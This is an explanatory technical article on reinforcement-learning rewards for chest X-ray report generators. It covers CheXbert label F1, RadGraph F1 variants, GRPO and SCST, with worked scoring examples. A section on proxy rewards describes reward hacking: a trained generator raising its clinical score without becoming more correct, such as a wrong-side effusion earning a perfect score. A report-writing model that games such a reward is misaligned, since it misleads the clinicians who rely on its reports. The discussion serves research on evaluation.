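# Clinical-accuracy rewards for training chest X-ray report generators: CheXbert, RadGraph and related scores

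## Why report generators are trained on a clinical score

A chest X-ray report generator is a model that writes a radiology report from one or more chest X-ray images. Chest radiography is the most common medical imaging study in the world, according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), and many regions have too few radiologists to read the images promptly. A good generator could draft reports for a radiologist to correct, or act as a second reader. Most generators learn by imitating radiologists' reports. Some research groups add another stage of training, in which the generator writes whole reports, a program scores each one for clinical agreement with the radiologist's report, and training makes reports like the high-scoring ones more likely. It is an open question how much this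 makes the reports more correct rather than only raising their scores.

### The report and the data

Radiology reports have a conventional structure, but it isn't universal. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) cites European guidance that lists four parts: the clinical referral (why the patient came), the technique, the findings and the impression. The findings describe everything the radiologist observed, including what is normal. The impression condenses the findings into a diagnosis or a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Generators usually write the findings and sometimes also the impression.

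The reference report, which serves as the model answer, is the radiologist's report for the same X-ray. Radiologists in routine care also have a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and earlier images, as Johnson and colleagues describe. A reference report may therefore mention that an effusion has grown since last week, which nobody could tell from a single image.

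Four collections of X-rays with reports recur in this field:

- MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies (a study is the set of images behind one report) of 65,379 patients at one Boston hospital.
- IU-Xray, also called Open-i, is the small Indiana collection that Demner-Fushman, Kohli and colleagues (2015), in *Preparing a collection of radiology examinations for distribution and retrieval*, released, with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports.
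- CheXpert Plus, which Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*, describe, adds 187,711 reports on 64,725 patients to an older set of images from Stanford.
- ReXGradient-160K covers 160,000 studies of 109,487 patients at 79 sites in three US health systems, as Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *ReXGradient-160K*, report. A separate set of 10,000 studies remains private, and *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for report generators, uses it for testing.

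The collections differ in ways that affect training. Almost all CheXpert Plus reports have an impression section, but only 47,328 have a findings section. IU-Xray is small enough that some groups use it only for testing.

### Learning the next word

The usual way to train a generator is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The generator receives the image and the opening words of the reference report, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the generator so that the word the radiologist actually wrote becomes more probable. For a reference report with words $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and an image $X$, the quantity to minimise is

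$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's adjustable weights. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, call this objective "agnostic to the clinical utility" of the report. A pair of sentences about pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall, makes the difficulty plain:

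*There is no pleural effusion.*
*There is a pleural effusion.*

"There is no pleural effusion" and "There is a pleural effusion" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Suppose the radiologist wrote the first. Generator A gives a probability of 0.95 to every word except "no", which gets only 0.3, while "a" gets nearly 0.7. Its loss on the sentence, in natural logarithms, is 1.41. Generator B gives 0.95 to every word except "There", which gets 0.2 because B divides the rest among equally correct openings, such as "No pleural effusion" or "The pleural spaces are clear". Its loss is 1.81. Generator A is better by the SFT objective, but if each generator writes its most probable words, A reports an effusion that is not there and B does not.

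A generator that matched the true probabilities everywhere would have the lowest possible loss, so the SFT objective is correct in principle. But an imperfect generator can wrongly negate a finding with little effect on the loss. The loss has one term for each word, and the term for "no" has the same form as the term for "There". Findings sections in ReXGradient-160K average about 32 tokens, so the term for a false negation is a small part of the total.

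Another weakness of SFT is exposure bias, which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) discuss in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. The generator is trained only to continue text that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any errors.

### Precision, recall and F1

A clinical score sets the wording aside and compares the medical content of the two reports. A program extracts a list of items from each report (disease labels if the program is CheXbert, findings and anatomy if it is RadGraph) and counts the matches. Precision is the share of items in the generated report that also occur in the reference report. Recall is the share of items in the reference report that also occur in the generated one. A generator that listed every known disease would have perfect recall and dreadful precision, and for this reason researchers usually report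 F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. Over many reports and several diseases there are two ways to average it, and they can give very different impressions. Take 100 invented pairs of reports and two observations:

| Observation | In both reports | Only in generated | Only in reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
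|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 32 | 8 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fracture | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Counts pooled | 33 | 9 | 11 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The macro average is the mean of the two observations' F1 values, 0.57. The micro average pools the counts before computing F1, which gives 0.77. If the generator stopped mentioning fractures, macro F1 would fall from 0.57 to 0.40, but micro F1 only from 0.77 to 0.76. Micro F1 therefore mostly measures performance on the common findings. Real data are at least as imbalanced as this example. In CheXpert Plus, 52% of training images are labeled as showing support devices (tubes, lines, pacemakers) and 4% as showing fractures. After SFT alone, Gundersen and colleagues' generator had a micro F1 of 49.0 and a macro F1 of 30.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, with labels from CheXbert.

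### Reinforcement learning on whole reports

F1 cannot directly replace the SFT loss because gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the generator's weights. F1 is computed from counts once the report is complete, so a tiny change in the weights either leaves it unchanged or makes it jump. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using the score as a reward, which does not require differentiating the scoring program. The generator samples a report, drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities, and the scoring program returns a reward. Training then raises the probability of the sampled words if the reward was high and lowers it if the reward was low.

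How high is high? Self-critical sequence training (SCST), which Rennie and colleagues devised for captions of everyday photographs, takes the generator's own ordinary output as the yardstick. For each image the generator produces a sampled text $Y$ and a second text $\hat{Y}$, made by choosing the most probable word at every step. The gradient of the loss is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\big(r(Y) - r(\hat{Y})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Y),$$

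where $r$ is the reward. If the sampled report scores 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4, the factor in brackets is 0.2 and training makes the sampled report more probable. If the sampled report scores 0.3, the factor is −0.1 and training makes it less probable. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible texts sum to one whatever the weights are, and it makes individual estimates less noisy. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, applied the same formula to chest X-ray reports after a first stage of SFT, although they describe their baseline as the expected reward of sampled reports.

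More recent work often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning in language models. Here the generator samples a group of $G$ reports for the same X-ray, and the group supplies the yardstick. The advantage of report $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If four sampled reports earn rewards of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.112. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the two reports above the mean more probable and the other two less so. Clipping limits how much a change in each word's probability can count towards the objective in one update, which keeps the steps small.

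This formula gives every token in a report the same advantage, so a report with nine true sentences and one false one can have all ten reinforced. Training can single out the false sentence only by comparing many samples over many X-rays. The formula also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the differences between rewards. If the four rewards had been 0.365, 0.355, 0.345 and 0.335, the advantages would have been exactly the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general treatment of such methods, notes that this normalisation gives extra weight to cases where the samples hardly differ. With a clinical score, a tiny difference between two reports may reflect only how the extractor parsed a phrase.

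GRPO normally also includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This KL penalty grows as the generator's word probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the generator as it was when reinforcement learning began. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the penalty's purpose as limiting how much the trained model can deviate. A coefficient sets its strength. The coefficient is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, with 64 samples per question, and 0.01 in Gundersen and colleagues' work, with eight reports per X-ray. The penalty helps to keep the text recognisable as a radiology report, but it does not directly make the text more accurate, since a fluent false report may be very close to what the starting model would have written.

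Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of reports on the same X-ray, one preferred to the other, without sampling new reports during training. It raises the probability of the preferred report relative to the other. The pairs typically come from the SFT model, and a scoring program can choose the preferred report in place of a radiologist.

### A proxy for a correct report

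In reinforcement learning for language models, a "reward model" is usually a model fitted to comparisons between outputs, often people's stated preferences. The clinical rewards in this field instead use a trained extractor, CheXbert or RadGraph, whose weights stay fixed while the generator trains. The extractor produces one list from the generated report and another from a radiologist's report, and a simple rule compares them. The reward therefore measures agreement with what one radiologist wrote, without using the X-ray or any radiologist's preference between generated reports.

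Labels taken from a report can differ widely from what other radiologists see in the image. Chambon and colleagues compared automatic labels with two sets of human annotations, one by radiologists who read only the reports and one by radiologists who looked only at the images. CheXbert's labels from the impression section reached a macro F1 of 0.93 against the report annotations, but 0.34 against the image annotations. The best result against the image annotations was 0.44, using labels from the findings section. The sets are small (339 and 154 cases), and part of the gap may arise because the original radiologist had the patient's history and earlier images, which the annotators did not. Still, a generator could match the reference report on every label and disagree with what other radiologists see in the X-ray.

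A clinical score is therefore a proxy reward, a quantity that a program can compute as a substitute for what people want, in this case a correct report. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving what it stands for. It involves no intent, because training makes high-scoring text more probable, including any wording that scores well for reasons unrelated to the patient.

The usual check is a held-out metric, a score not used in the reward. Without one, two of the training runs in Rennie and colleagues' captioning experiments would both have looked successful, because each raised the score it was trained on. Training on METEOR, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr, a similar measure, from 90.9 to 80.5. Training on CIDEr instead raised CIDEr to 106.3 and also improved the other three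 measures, including METEOR.

Gundersen and colleagues used RadCliQ as their reward. RadCliQ is a composite that includes RadGraph F1 and a CheXbert-based comparison, so a gain in RadGraph F1 after that training is weak independent evidence of improvement. They treated GREEN as a held-out metric. GREEN uses a language model to list errors and matched findings, and it is a better check because it is not part of RadCliQ. But it also compares the generated report with the reference report, so it cannot reveal a mistake that both reports share.

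## How CheXbert labels become a reward

The simplest clinical reward reduces the generated report and the reference report to short lists of disease labels and measures how well the lists agree. The lists come from a program called a labeller, which researchers first built to prepare training data for image classifiers. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced rules that extract labels from existing reports, so that 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford could be labelled without radiologists reading each one again. CheXbert, a neural network trained partly on the output of those rules, now supplies the labels for most of the rewards discussed here.

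### The rule-based CheXpert labeller

The CheXpert list has 14 observations. Twelve are abnormalities, including cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion. The other two are support devices and "No Finding", which means the report describes no abnormality. Irvin and colleagues chose the observations for their clinical relevance and their frequency in reports. Each observation gets one of four states: positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means the report does not mention it. "No Finding" can only be positive or blank.

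The labeller first searches the impression section for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, using rules based on the grammar of the sentence. It tries some of its uncertainty rules before the negation rules, because a negation rule for "exclude" would otherwise make pneumothorax negative in "cannot exclude pneumothorax". A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. Finally, the labeller combines the mentions of each observation. The observation is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative.

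Two radiologists labelled 1,000 reports to test the rules. The labeller's average F1 across observations was 0.95 for detecting mentions, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty.

### CheXbert and its accuracy

CheXbert is a version of BERT, a language model that converts text into vectors. It turns a whole report into one vector, and 14 small classifiers, one per observation, use that vector to assign states. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained it in two steps. They first used 190,460 reports labelled by the rule-based labeller, which took no radiologist's time but carried over the labeller's mistakes. They then continued training on the 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled, holding back a quarter to choose the best version. To enlarge this small set, they translated each report into German and back, which could change "rib fracture" to "broken ribs". A physician who checked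 100 of these translations found a major change or loss of meaning in 14.

The test used 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a hospital whose reports were not used in training. With one radiologist's labels as the truth, CheXbert reached an F1 of 0.798, the rule-based labeller 0.743 and a second radiologist 0.805. This F1 measures how well CheXbert's labels agree with the radiologist's, whereas the reward uses a different F1. It averages separate F1 values for recognising positive, negative and uncertain statements, weighted by how often each occurs. The table shows that accuracy varies a good deal between observations. It also gives the share of the 190,460 Stanford reports that the rule-based labeller assigned to each state.

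| Observation | CheXbert's F1 | Positive | Uncertain | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.940 | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.928 | 9.3% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.919 | 40.4% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Support devices | 0.888 | 56.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Edema | 0.881 | 26.1% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| Consolidation | 0.877 | 6.8% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| Pneumonia | 0.835 | 2.4% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
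| Cardiomegaly | 0.815 | 12.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Fracture | 0.791 | 3.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Lung opacity | 0.741 | 49.4% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.713 | 4.8% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Lung lesion | 0.664 | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| No Finding | 0.640 | 8.8% | – | – |
| Other pleural abnormality | 0.534 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Several of CheXbert's weakest results are for rare observations, where the estimates are also imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for "other pleural abnormality" runs from 0.37 to 0.67. A reward for reporting a lung lesion is therefore noisier than one for reporting an effusion. CheXbert may also be less reliable on generated reports because it learned mostly from impression sections, whereas generators mostly write findings sections, which are longer and contain more statements about normal anatomy.

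CheXbert is also fast, which helps when training must score every sampled report. On one GPU, it labelled all 190,460 impressions in about 18 minutes, or roughly 176 a second. The rule-based labeller took 36 hours on a CPU.

### From two label vectors to a number

The first step reduces the four states to two. The usual rule turns positive and uncertain into 1, and negative and blank into 0. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes this rule, and *f1chexbert.py* in RadEval, an open-source collection of report metrics, applies it.

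Counting "uncertain" as positive makes a large difference for some observations. In the Stanford reports, 77% of the pneumonia labels that become 1 under this rule were uncertain. A generated report that asserts pneumonia therefore gets the same pneumonia label as a reference report that only mentions it as possible. No single rule is clearly right for every observation. When Irvin and colleagues trained image classifiers on their labels, treating "uncertain" as positive gave a higher area under the ROC curve for atelectasis (0.858 against 0.811), but treating it as negative gave a higher one for consolidation (0.932 against 0.899). The validation set had only 200 studies, and the confidence intervals overlap.

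The second step selects the labels. One version of the score uses all 14, and another uses only five: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Irvin and colleagues chose these five for their clinical importance and prevalence, and CheXbert recognises all of them fairly well. But the five-label version leaves out pneumothorax, pneumonia, fractures and lung lesions.

The third step computes F1. Let $u_i$ be 1 if observation $i$ is positive in the generated report and 0 otherwise, and let $v_i$ be the same for the reference report. Then

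$$F_1(u,v) = \frac{2\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sum_i u_i + \sum_i v_i}.$$

If neither report has a positive label, the score is zero divided by zero, and the programmer has to choose a value. This happens often with five labels, because a normal report has none of them. With 14 labels, two normal reports usually share a positive "No Finding" label and score 1.

Training typically applies the formula to one pair of reports at a time. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 14 labels and adds a small reward for similar wording late in training. *EditGRPO* (2025) uses a 14-label F1 as one term of its reward.

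Evaluation often pools the counts over the whole test set instead, which can give a different result. Suppose one generated report has the single correct label (F1 of 1), while another has two of five correct labels and one false one (F1 of 0.5). The mean is 0.75, but the pooled F1 is only 0.60 because the second report contributes more labels. Macro F1 differs more from the reward. It gives fractures as much weight as effusions, whereas in a per-report reward fractures matter only in the few X-rays where the generated or reference report mentions them. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) counters this by giving rare observations more weight in the reward.

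Published figures for "CheXbert F1" (or "CheXpert F1", often the same thing under another name) are therefore not comparable unless the variant is the same. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *VividMed*, report four variants for one generator on the same test reports:

| | 14 labels | 5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.370 | 0.512 |
| Micro F1 | 0.529 | 0.598 |

### A perfect score for the wrong effusion

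Suppose the radiologist wrote "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." and the generator wrote "Large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." If CheXbert labels both reports as intended, pleural effusion is positive, pneumothorax is negative and everything else is blank. Each vector has a single 1, in the same place, so F1 is $2 \times 1/(1+1) = 1$. The generated report gets the highest possible reward even though the size and side are both wrong, which could affect a doctor's decision about whether and where to drain the fluid.

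Other candidates show what the score does and does not penalise, again assuming that CheXbert makes no mistakes:

| Generated report | F1, 14 labels | F1, 5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 1 | 1 |
| Small left pleural effusion. | 1 | 1 |
| Possible small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 1 | 1 |
| Small left pleural effusion. Mild left basal atelectasis. No pneumothorax. | 0.67 | 0.67 |
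| Small left pleural effusion. Large left pneumothorax. | 0.67 | 1 |
| No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. | 0 | 0 |

A reward based on all 14 CheXbert labels penalizes an invented large pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, as much as an invented mild atelectasis. The five-label version doesn't penalize the invented pneumothorax at all, because pneumothorax isn't one of its labels.

The labels omit position, just as they omit side and size. A breathing tube in the windpipe and one pushed too far, into the right main bronchus, both make "support devices" positive. That label is the most common positive one in the Stanford reports.

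The labels also omit change over time, so "the effusion has grown" and "the effusion has shrunk" get the same label. Statements that nothing has changed can be labelled "uncertain". Irvin and colleagues give the example "heart size is stable", because a stable heart may be normal or enlarged. Smit and colleagues likewise count "uncertain" as the correct label for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest, in the sentence "Normal heart size, mediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged in appearance". This labelling is reasonable, but the conversion to 0 and 1 then turns "unchanged" into a positive finding. A generator could match a reference report on this label by writing that the contours are unchanged, even if it has never received an earlier image.

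*Reconfigurable Radiology Labels Without Relabeling* (Delbrouck, Van Veen and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 58 labels and found that 43% of studies include findings beyond the 14 CheXpert labels. The "No Finding" label helps somewhat, because CheXbert can leave it blank when a report describes an abnormality that the other labels don't cover. But a blank does not identify the abnormality, and "No Finding" is among the labels that CheXbert gets wrong most often. SRR-BERT, a newer labeller included in *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has 55 labels. A longer list covers more diseases, but it does not add side or size unless the labels distinguish them.

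The reward also treats a denied finding and an unmentioned one alike, since both become 0. Radiologists explicitly deny a pneumothorax in a quarter of the Stanford reports. If a doctor ordered the X-ray to check for one after inserting a line, "no pneumothorax" is the result the doctor needs, yet omitting it doesn't lower the generator's reward. One defense of the rule is that radiologists often don't mention normal structures. A reward could keep the distinction by scoring negative labels separately, as Smit and colleagues do when they test CheXbert.

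F1 can also favour naming several diagnoses over choosing one. Suppose an X-ray is ambiguous and the reference report will contain either atelectasis or pneumonia, each with probability one half, and no other positive label. A generated report that names only one of them scores 1 or 0, an average of 0.5, while a report that names both always scores 0.67. Because "uncertain" counts as positive, "atelectasis or pneumonia", which may be good radiology, scores the same 0.67 as asserting that the patient has both, which is not.

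### Why the reward moves in jumps

Most changes to a report don't alter its labels, but one that does can change the reward a lot. If the reference report has only one positive label, the reward is 0 when the generated report lacks that label. When the generated report has it, the reward is 1 with no false positives, 0.67 with one, 0.5 with two and 0.4 with three. The reward moves in smaller steps when the reference report has many positive labels. For example, missing one of five lowers it only from 1 to 0.89.

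GRPO learns only from differences in reward between reports sampled for the same X-ray. Lu and colleagues sampled eight reports per X-ray and found an average of only 2.6 distinct rewards among them. In 35.5% of the groups, all eight rewards were equal, so every advantage was zero and the generator learned nothing from the label reward. They then selected X-rays for which the generator's sampled reports had differed in their labels. This cut the share of groups with equal rewards to 16.9% and raised the average number of distinct rewards to 3.6.

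When the rewards differ, a single label can dominate the update. Suppose three of four sampled reports have a reward of 1, and the fourth has 0.67 because CheXbert found an extra label in it. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the first three have advantages of 0.58 and the fourth has −1.73. If CheXbert assigned the extra label by mistake, training strongly penalizes a correct report. *REVA-PO* (2026) found that label F1 varied strongly within groups of four reports, and abandoned it as a reward after training repeatedly collapsed early.

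### Comparing embeddings instead of labels

A smoother score skips the 14 decisions and compares the vectors from which CheXbert makes them. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors (embeddings) for the generated and the reference report, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between the CheXbert embeddings of the generated and reference reports is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls gradually as they diverge. Two generated reports with identical labels can therefore receive different scores, which lets GRPO distinguish between them. RadCliQ also uses this similarity as its CheXbert-based component.

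Cosine similarity can behave differently from label F1. When Luo and colleagues added training on locating findings in the image, their generator's macro F1 over 14 labels rose from 0.346 to 0.370, but its CheXbert similarity barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.445. The similarity is also harder to interpret, because a drop does not show which finding is wrong and may come from harmless differences in wording. It also does not reliably capture details the labels omit, such as the size and side of an effusion. The vectors for a small left effusion and a large right one will probably differ a little, but CheXbert was trained to predict only the 14 labels, so it did not learn to make that difference reflect the clinical importance of size or side.

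## How RadGraph's findings and relations become a reward

CheXbert reduces "small left pleural effusion" to a single label, so a report with the wrong size and side can still get a full score. RadGraph keeps more of the sentence's detail. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced both a scheme for annotating chest X-ray reports and a model that applies it automatically, and the name refers to both. The model turns a report into a graph whose nodes are words or short phrases and whose edges are the relations between them. A RadGraph reward measures how much the generated report's graph overlaps with the reference report's graph.

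### Entities and relations

An entity is an unbroken stretch of text, usually one or two words. It is either anatomy, such as "lung" or "left", or an observation. Observations include diseases, visible features and descriptive words such as "increased", and each is labeled definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. "No pneumothorax" contains one entity, "pneumothorax", labeled definitely absent.

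Three kinds of relation connect the entities, and each has a direction:

- *Modify* runs from a describing word to the word it describes, either between two observations ("small" to "effusion") or between two anatomy entities ("lower" to "lobe").
- *Located at* runs from an observation to an anatomy entity.
- *Suggestive of* runs from one observation to another that the radiologist infers from it, for example from "opacity" to "infection".

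In "small left pleural effusion", "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural", so the graph records the effusion's size and side. The scheme is meant for the findings and impression sections and leaves out the patient's history. In the training reports that radiologists annotated, 88% of the sentences in those sections contained at least one annotation.

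### How accurately the model builds the graph

Jain and colleagues had radiologists annotate 500 MIMIC-CXR reports for development, with one radiologist per report, which gave 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. They kept 15% of these reports for tuning and trained the model on the rest. The test set was another 100 reports, half from MIMIC-CXR in Boston and half from Stanford's CheXpert collection. Two radiologists independently annotated each test report, and the table compares the model's F1 with the F1 between the two radiologists. An entity counts as correct only if its boundaries and type are both right, and a relation only if its type and both of its entities are right.

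| | Boston: radiologists | Boston: model | Stanford: radiologists | Stanford: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| Observation, present | 0.981 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.884 |
| Observation, uncertain | 0.953 | 0.700 | 0.757 | 0.714 |
| Observation, absent | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.910 |
| **All entities (micro)** | 0.988 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.905 |
| Modify | 0.952 | 0.804 | 0.741 | 0.709 |
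| Located at | 0.949 | 0.861 | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| Suggestive of | 0.830 | 0.685 | 0.592 | 0.588 |
| **All relations (micro)** | 0.947 | 0.823 | 0.745 | 0.725 |

The model finds entities well, except for uncertain observations, but is less good at finding relations. On the Stanford reports it comes close to the radiologists, but mainly because they agreed much less with each other there. Their agreement on relations, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 0.84 on the Boston reports and 0.40 on the Stanford ones. Some of their disagreements have no clinical meaning. In "bands of coarse linear opacity", one radiologist made "bands", "coarse" and "linear" all modify "opacity", while the other linked the four words in a chain. For "right greater than left pleural effusions", the scheme does not specify a single correct graph.

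The reward compares two graphs, one extracted from the generated report and one from the radiologist's. If both reports use the same phrase, the extraction model will usually make the same mistake in both, and the reward won't fall. If they express the same finding differently, a mistake in either graph can remove a match. Extraction errors therefore tend to favour reports that copy the radiologist's phrasing.

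### Entity rewards before RadGraph

Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, had already rewarded generators for matching medical terms. They used Stanza, a language-processing toolkit with models for clinical text, to list the disease and anatomy entities in each report. Let $E_{\text{gen}}$ be the list from the generated report and $E_{\text{ref}}$ the list from the reference report. Precision and recall are then

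$$\text{pr} = \frac{1}{|E_{\text{gen}}|}\sum_{e \in E_{\text{gen}}} \delta(e, E_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{rc} = \frac{1}{|E_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{e \in E_{\text{ref}}} \delta(e, E_{\text{gen}}),$$

where $\delta(e,E)$ is 1 if $e$ occurs in $E$ and 0 otherwise. The harmonic mean of the two is the exact entity match reward, $\text{fact}_{\text{ENT}}$.

This reward ignores negation. In an example from Miura and colleagues, the generated report describes a left effusion that has grown, while the reference report states that there is no effusion. The pair still scores 33.3 out of 100 because both reports contain the entities "pleural" and "effusion".

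Their second reward, the entailing entity match reward or $\text{fact}_{\text{ENTNLI}}$, adds a check for contradictions. For each entity $e$, the program takes the sentence $h$ that contains it and finds the most similar sentence $\hat{p}$ in the other report. It measures similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts through vectors for their words. A classifier for natural language inference (NLI) then decides whether $\hat{p}$ entails $h$, contradicts it or does neither. The reward replaces $\delta$ with

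$$\phi(e,E) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \in E \text{ and } \text{nli}(\hat{p},h) \neq \text{contradiction},\\ 1 & \text{if } \text{nli}(\hat{p},h) = \text{entailment},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the classifier should find a contradiction, so "pleural" and "effusion" in the generated report no longer count as matches. The second line of the formula also credits a term missing from the other report if the term's sentence follows from what that report states, which allows some paraphrases to score.

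The classifier's accuracy limits how reliable the check can be. After training on general medical sentence pairs, the classifier was right on 53.3% of 480 test pairs from radiology reports. Miura and colleagues then used rules to build 6,000 more training pairs from MIMIC-CXR, which raised its accuracy to 77.8%.

RadGraph's labels make this separate check unnecessary for plain negation, because an effusion labelled "present" does not match one labelled "absent". Delbrouck and colleagues, who turned RadGraph into a reward in 2022, list two advantages: the score doesn't depend on another model to pair up sentences, and the entity extractor was trained on chest X-ray reports rather than general biomedical text. They argue that their simplest reward in theory captures both earlier ones. But it does not reproduce the entailment rule, so a correct paraphrase that uses different terms gets no credit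 for them.

### Simple, partial and complete RadGraph F1

All three of Delbrouck and colleagues' rewards turn each graph into a set of items and compute F1 between the two sets. F1 is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. In the simple variant, each item is an entity with its label. The partial variant adds a 1 if the entity has a relation and a 0 if it doesn't. The complete variant has one item for each relation, containing the entity, its label, the entity that the relation points to and the type of relation. If an entity has no relation of its own, the complete variant includes it with only its label, as in the simple variant.

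Delbrouck and colleagues illustrate the sets with a report of increased opacity in the right lower lobe, suggesting infection, and no pneumothorax:

| Entity | Simple | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right, anatomy | right, anatomy, 1 | right, anatomy, modify → lobe |
| lower | lower, anatomy | lower, anatomy, 1 | lower, anatomy, modify → lobe |
| lobe | lobe, anatomy | lobe, anatomy, 0 | lobe, anatomy |
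| increased | increased, present | increased, present, 1 | increased, present, modify → opacity |
| opacity | opacity, present | opacity, present, 1 | opacity, present, located at → lobe; opacity, present, suggestive of → infection |
| infection | infection, present | infection, present, 0 | infection, present |
| pneumothorax | pneumothorax, absent | pneumothorax, absent, 0 | pneumothorax, absent |

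The example shows that a relation counts only for the entity where it starts, which the verbal definition leaves unclear. "Lobe" gets a 0 in the partial variant even though three relations point to it.

The released software calls the paper's rewards $\text{RG}_E$, $\text{RG}_{ER}$ and $\text{RG}_{\overline{ER}}$ "radgraph_simple", "radgraph_partial" and "radgraph_complete". Delbrouck's code repository, *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Graph-Based Rewards*, lists the best generator's scores on these as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.235, which match the paper's 37.1, 34.7 and 23.5. A published "RadGraph F1" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the variant, since the same reports can score 0.371 or 0.235. The *RadGraph* Python package now provides the score, and the RadEval package of Xu and colleagues also supplies metrics as ready-made reward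 functions for GRPO.

### The wrong effusion scores 0.6

Suppose again that the reference report is "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." and the generated report is "Large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." CheXbert labels give this pair a perfect score. Each report has five RadGraph entities, and three of them match: "pleural", "effusion" (present) and "pneumothorax" (absent). Precision and recall are both 3/5, so the simple score is 0.6.

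The complete variant gives 0.6 as well. The reference report's five items are "small" modifying "effusion", "left" modifying "pleural", "effusion" located at "pleural", "pleural" on its own and "pneumothorax" on its own. Replacing "small" with "large" and "left" with "right" changes only the first two, so three of the five still match. The partial score is also 0.6, because the new words have relations, as the old ones did.

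The following scores for other generated reports assume annotations by hand according to the scheme, with no extraction errors:

| Generated report | Simple | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Minor left pleural fluid. No pneumothorax. | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Small left pleural effusion. | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Small left pleural effusion. Mild left basal atelectasis. No pneumothorax. | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
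| Small left pleural effusion. Large left pneumothorax. | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

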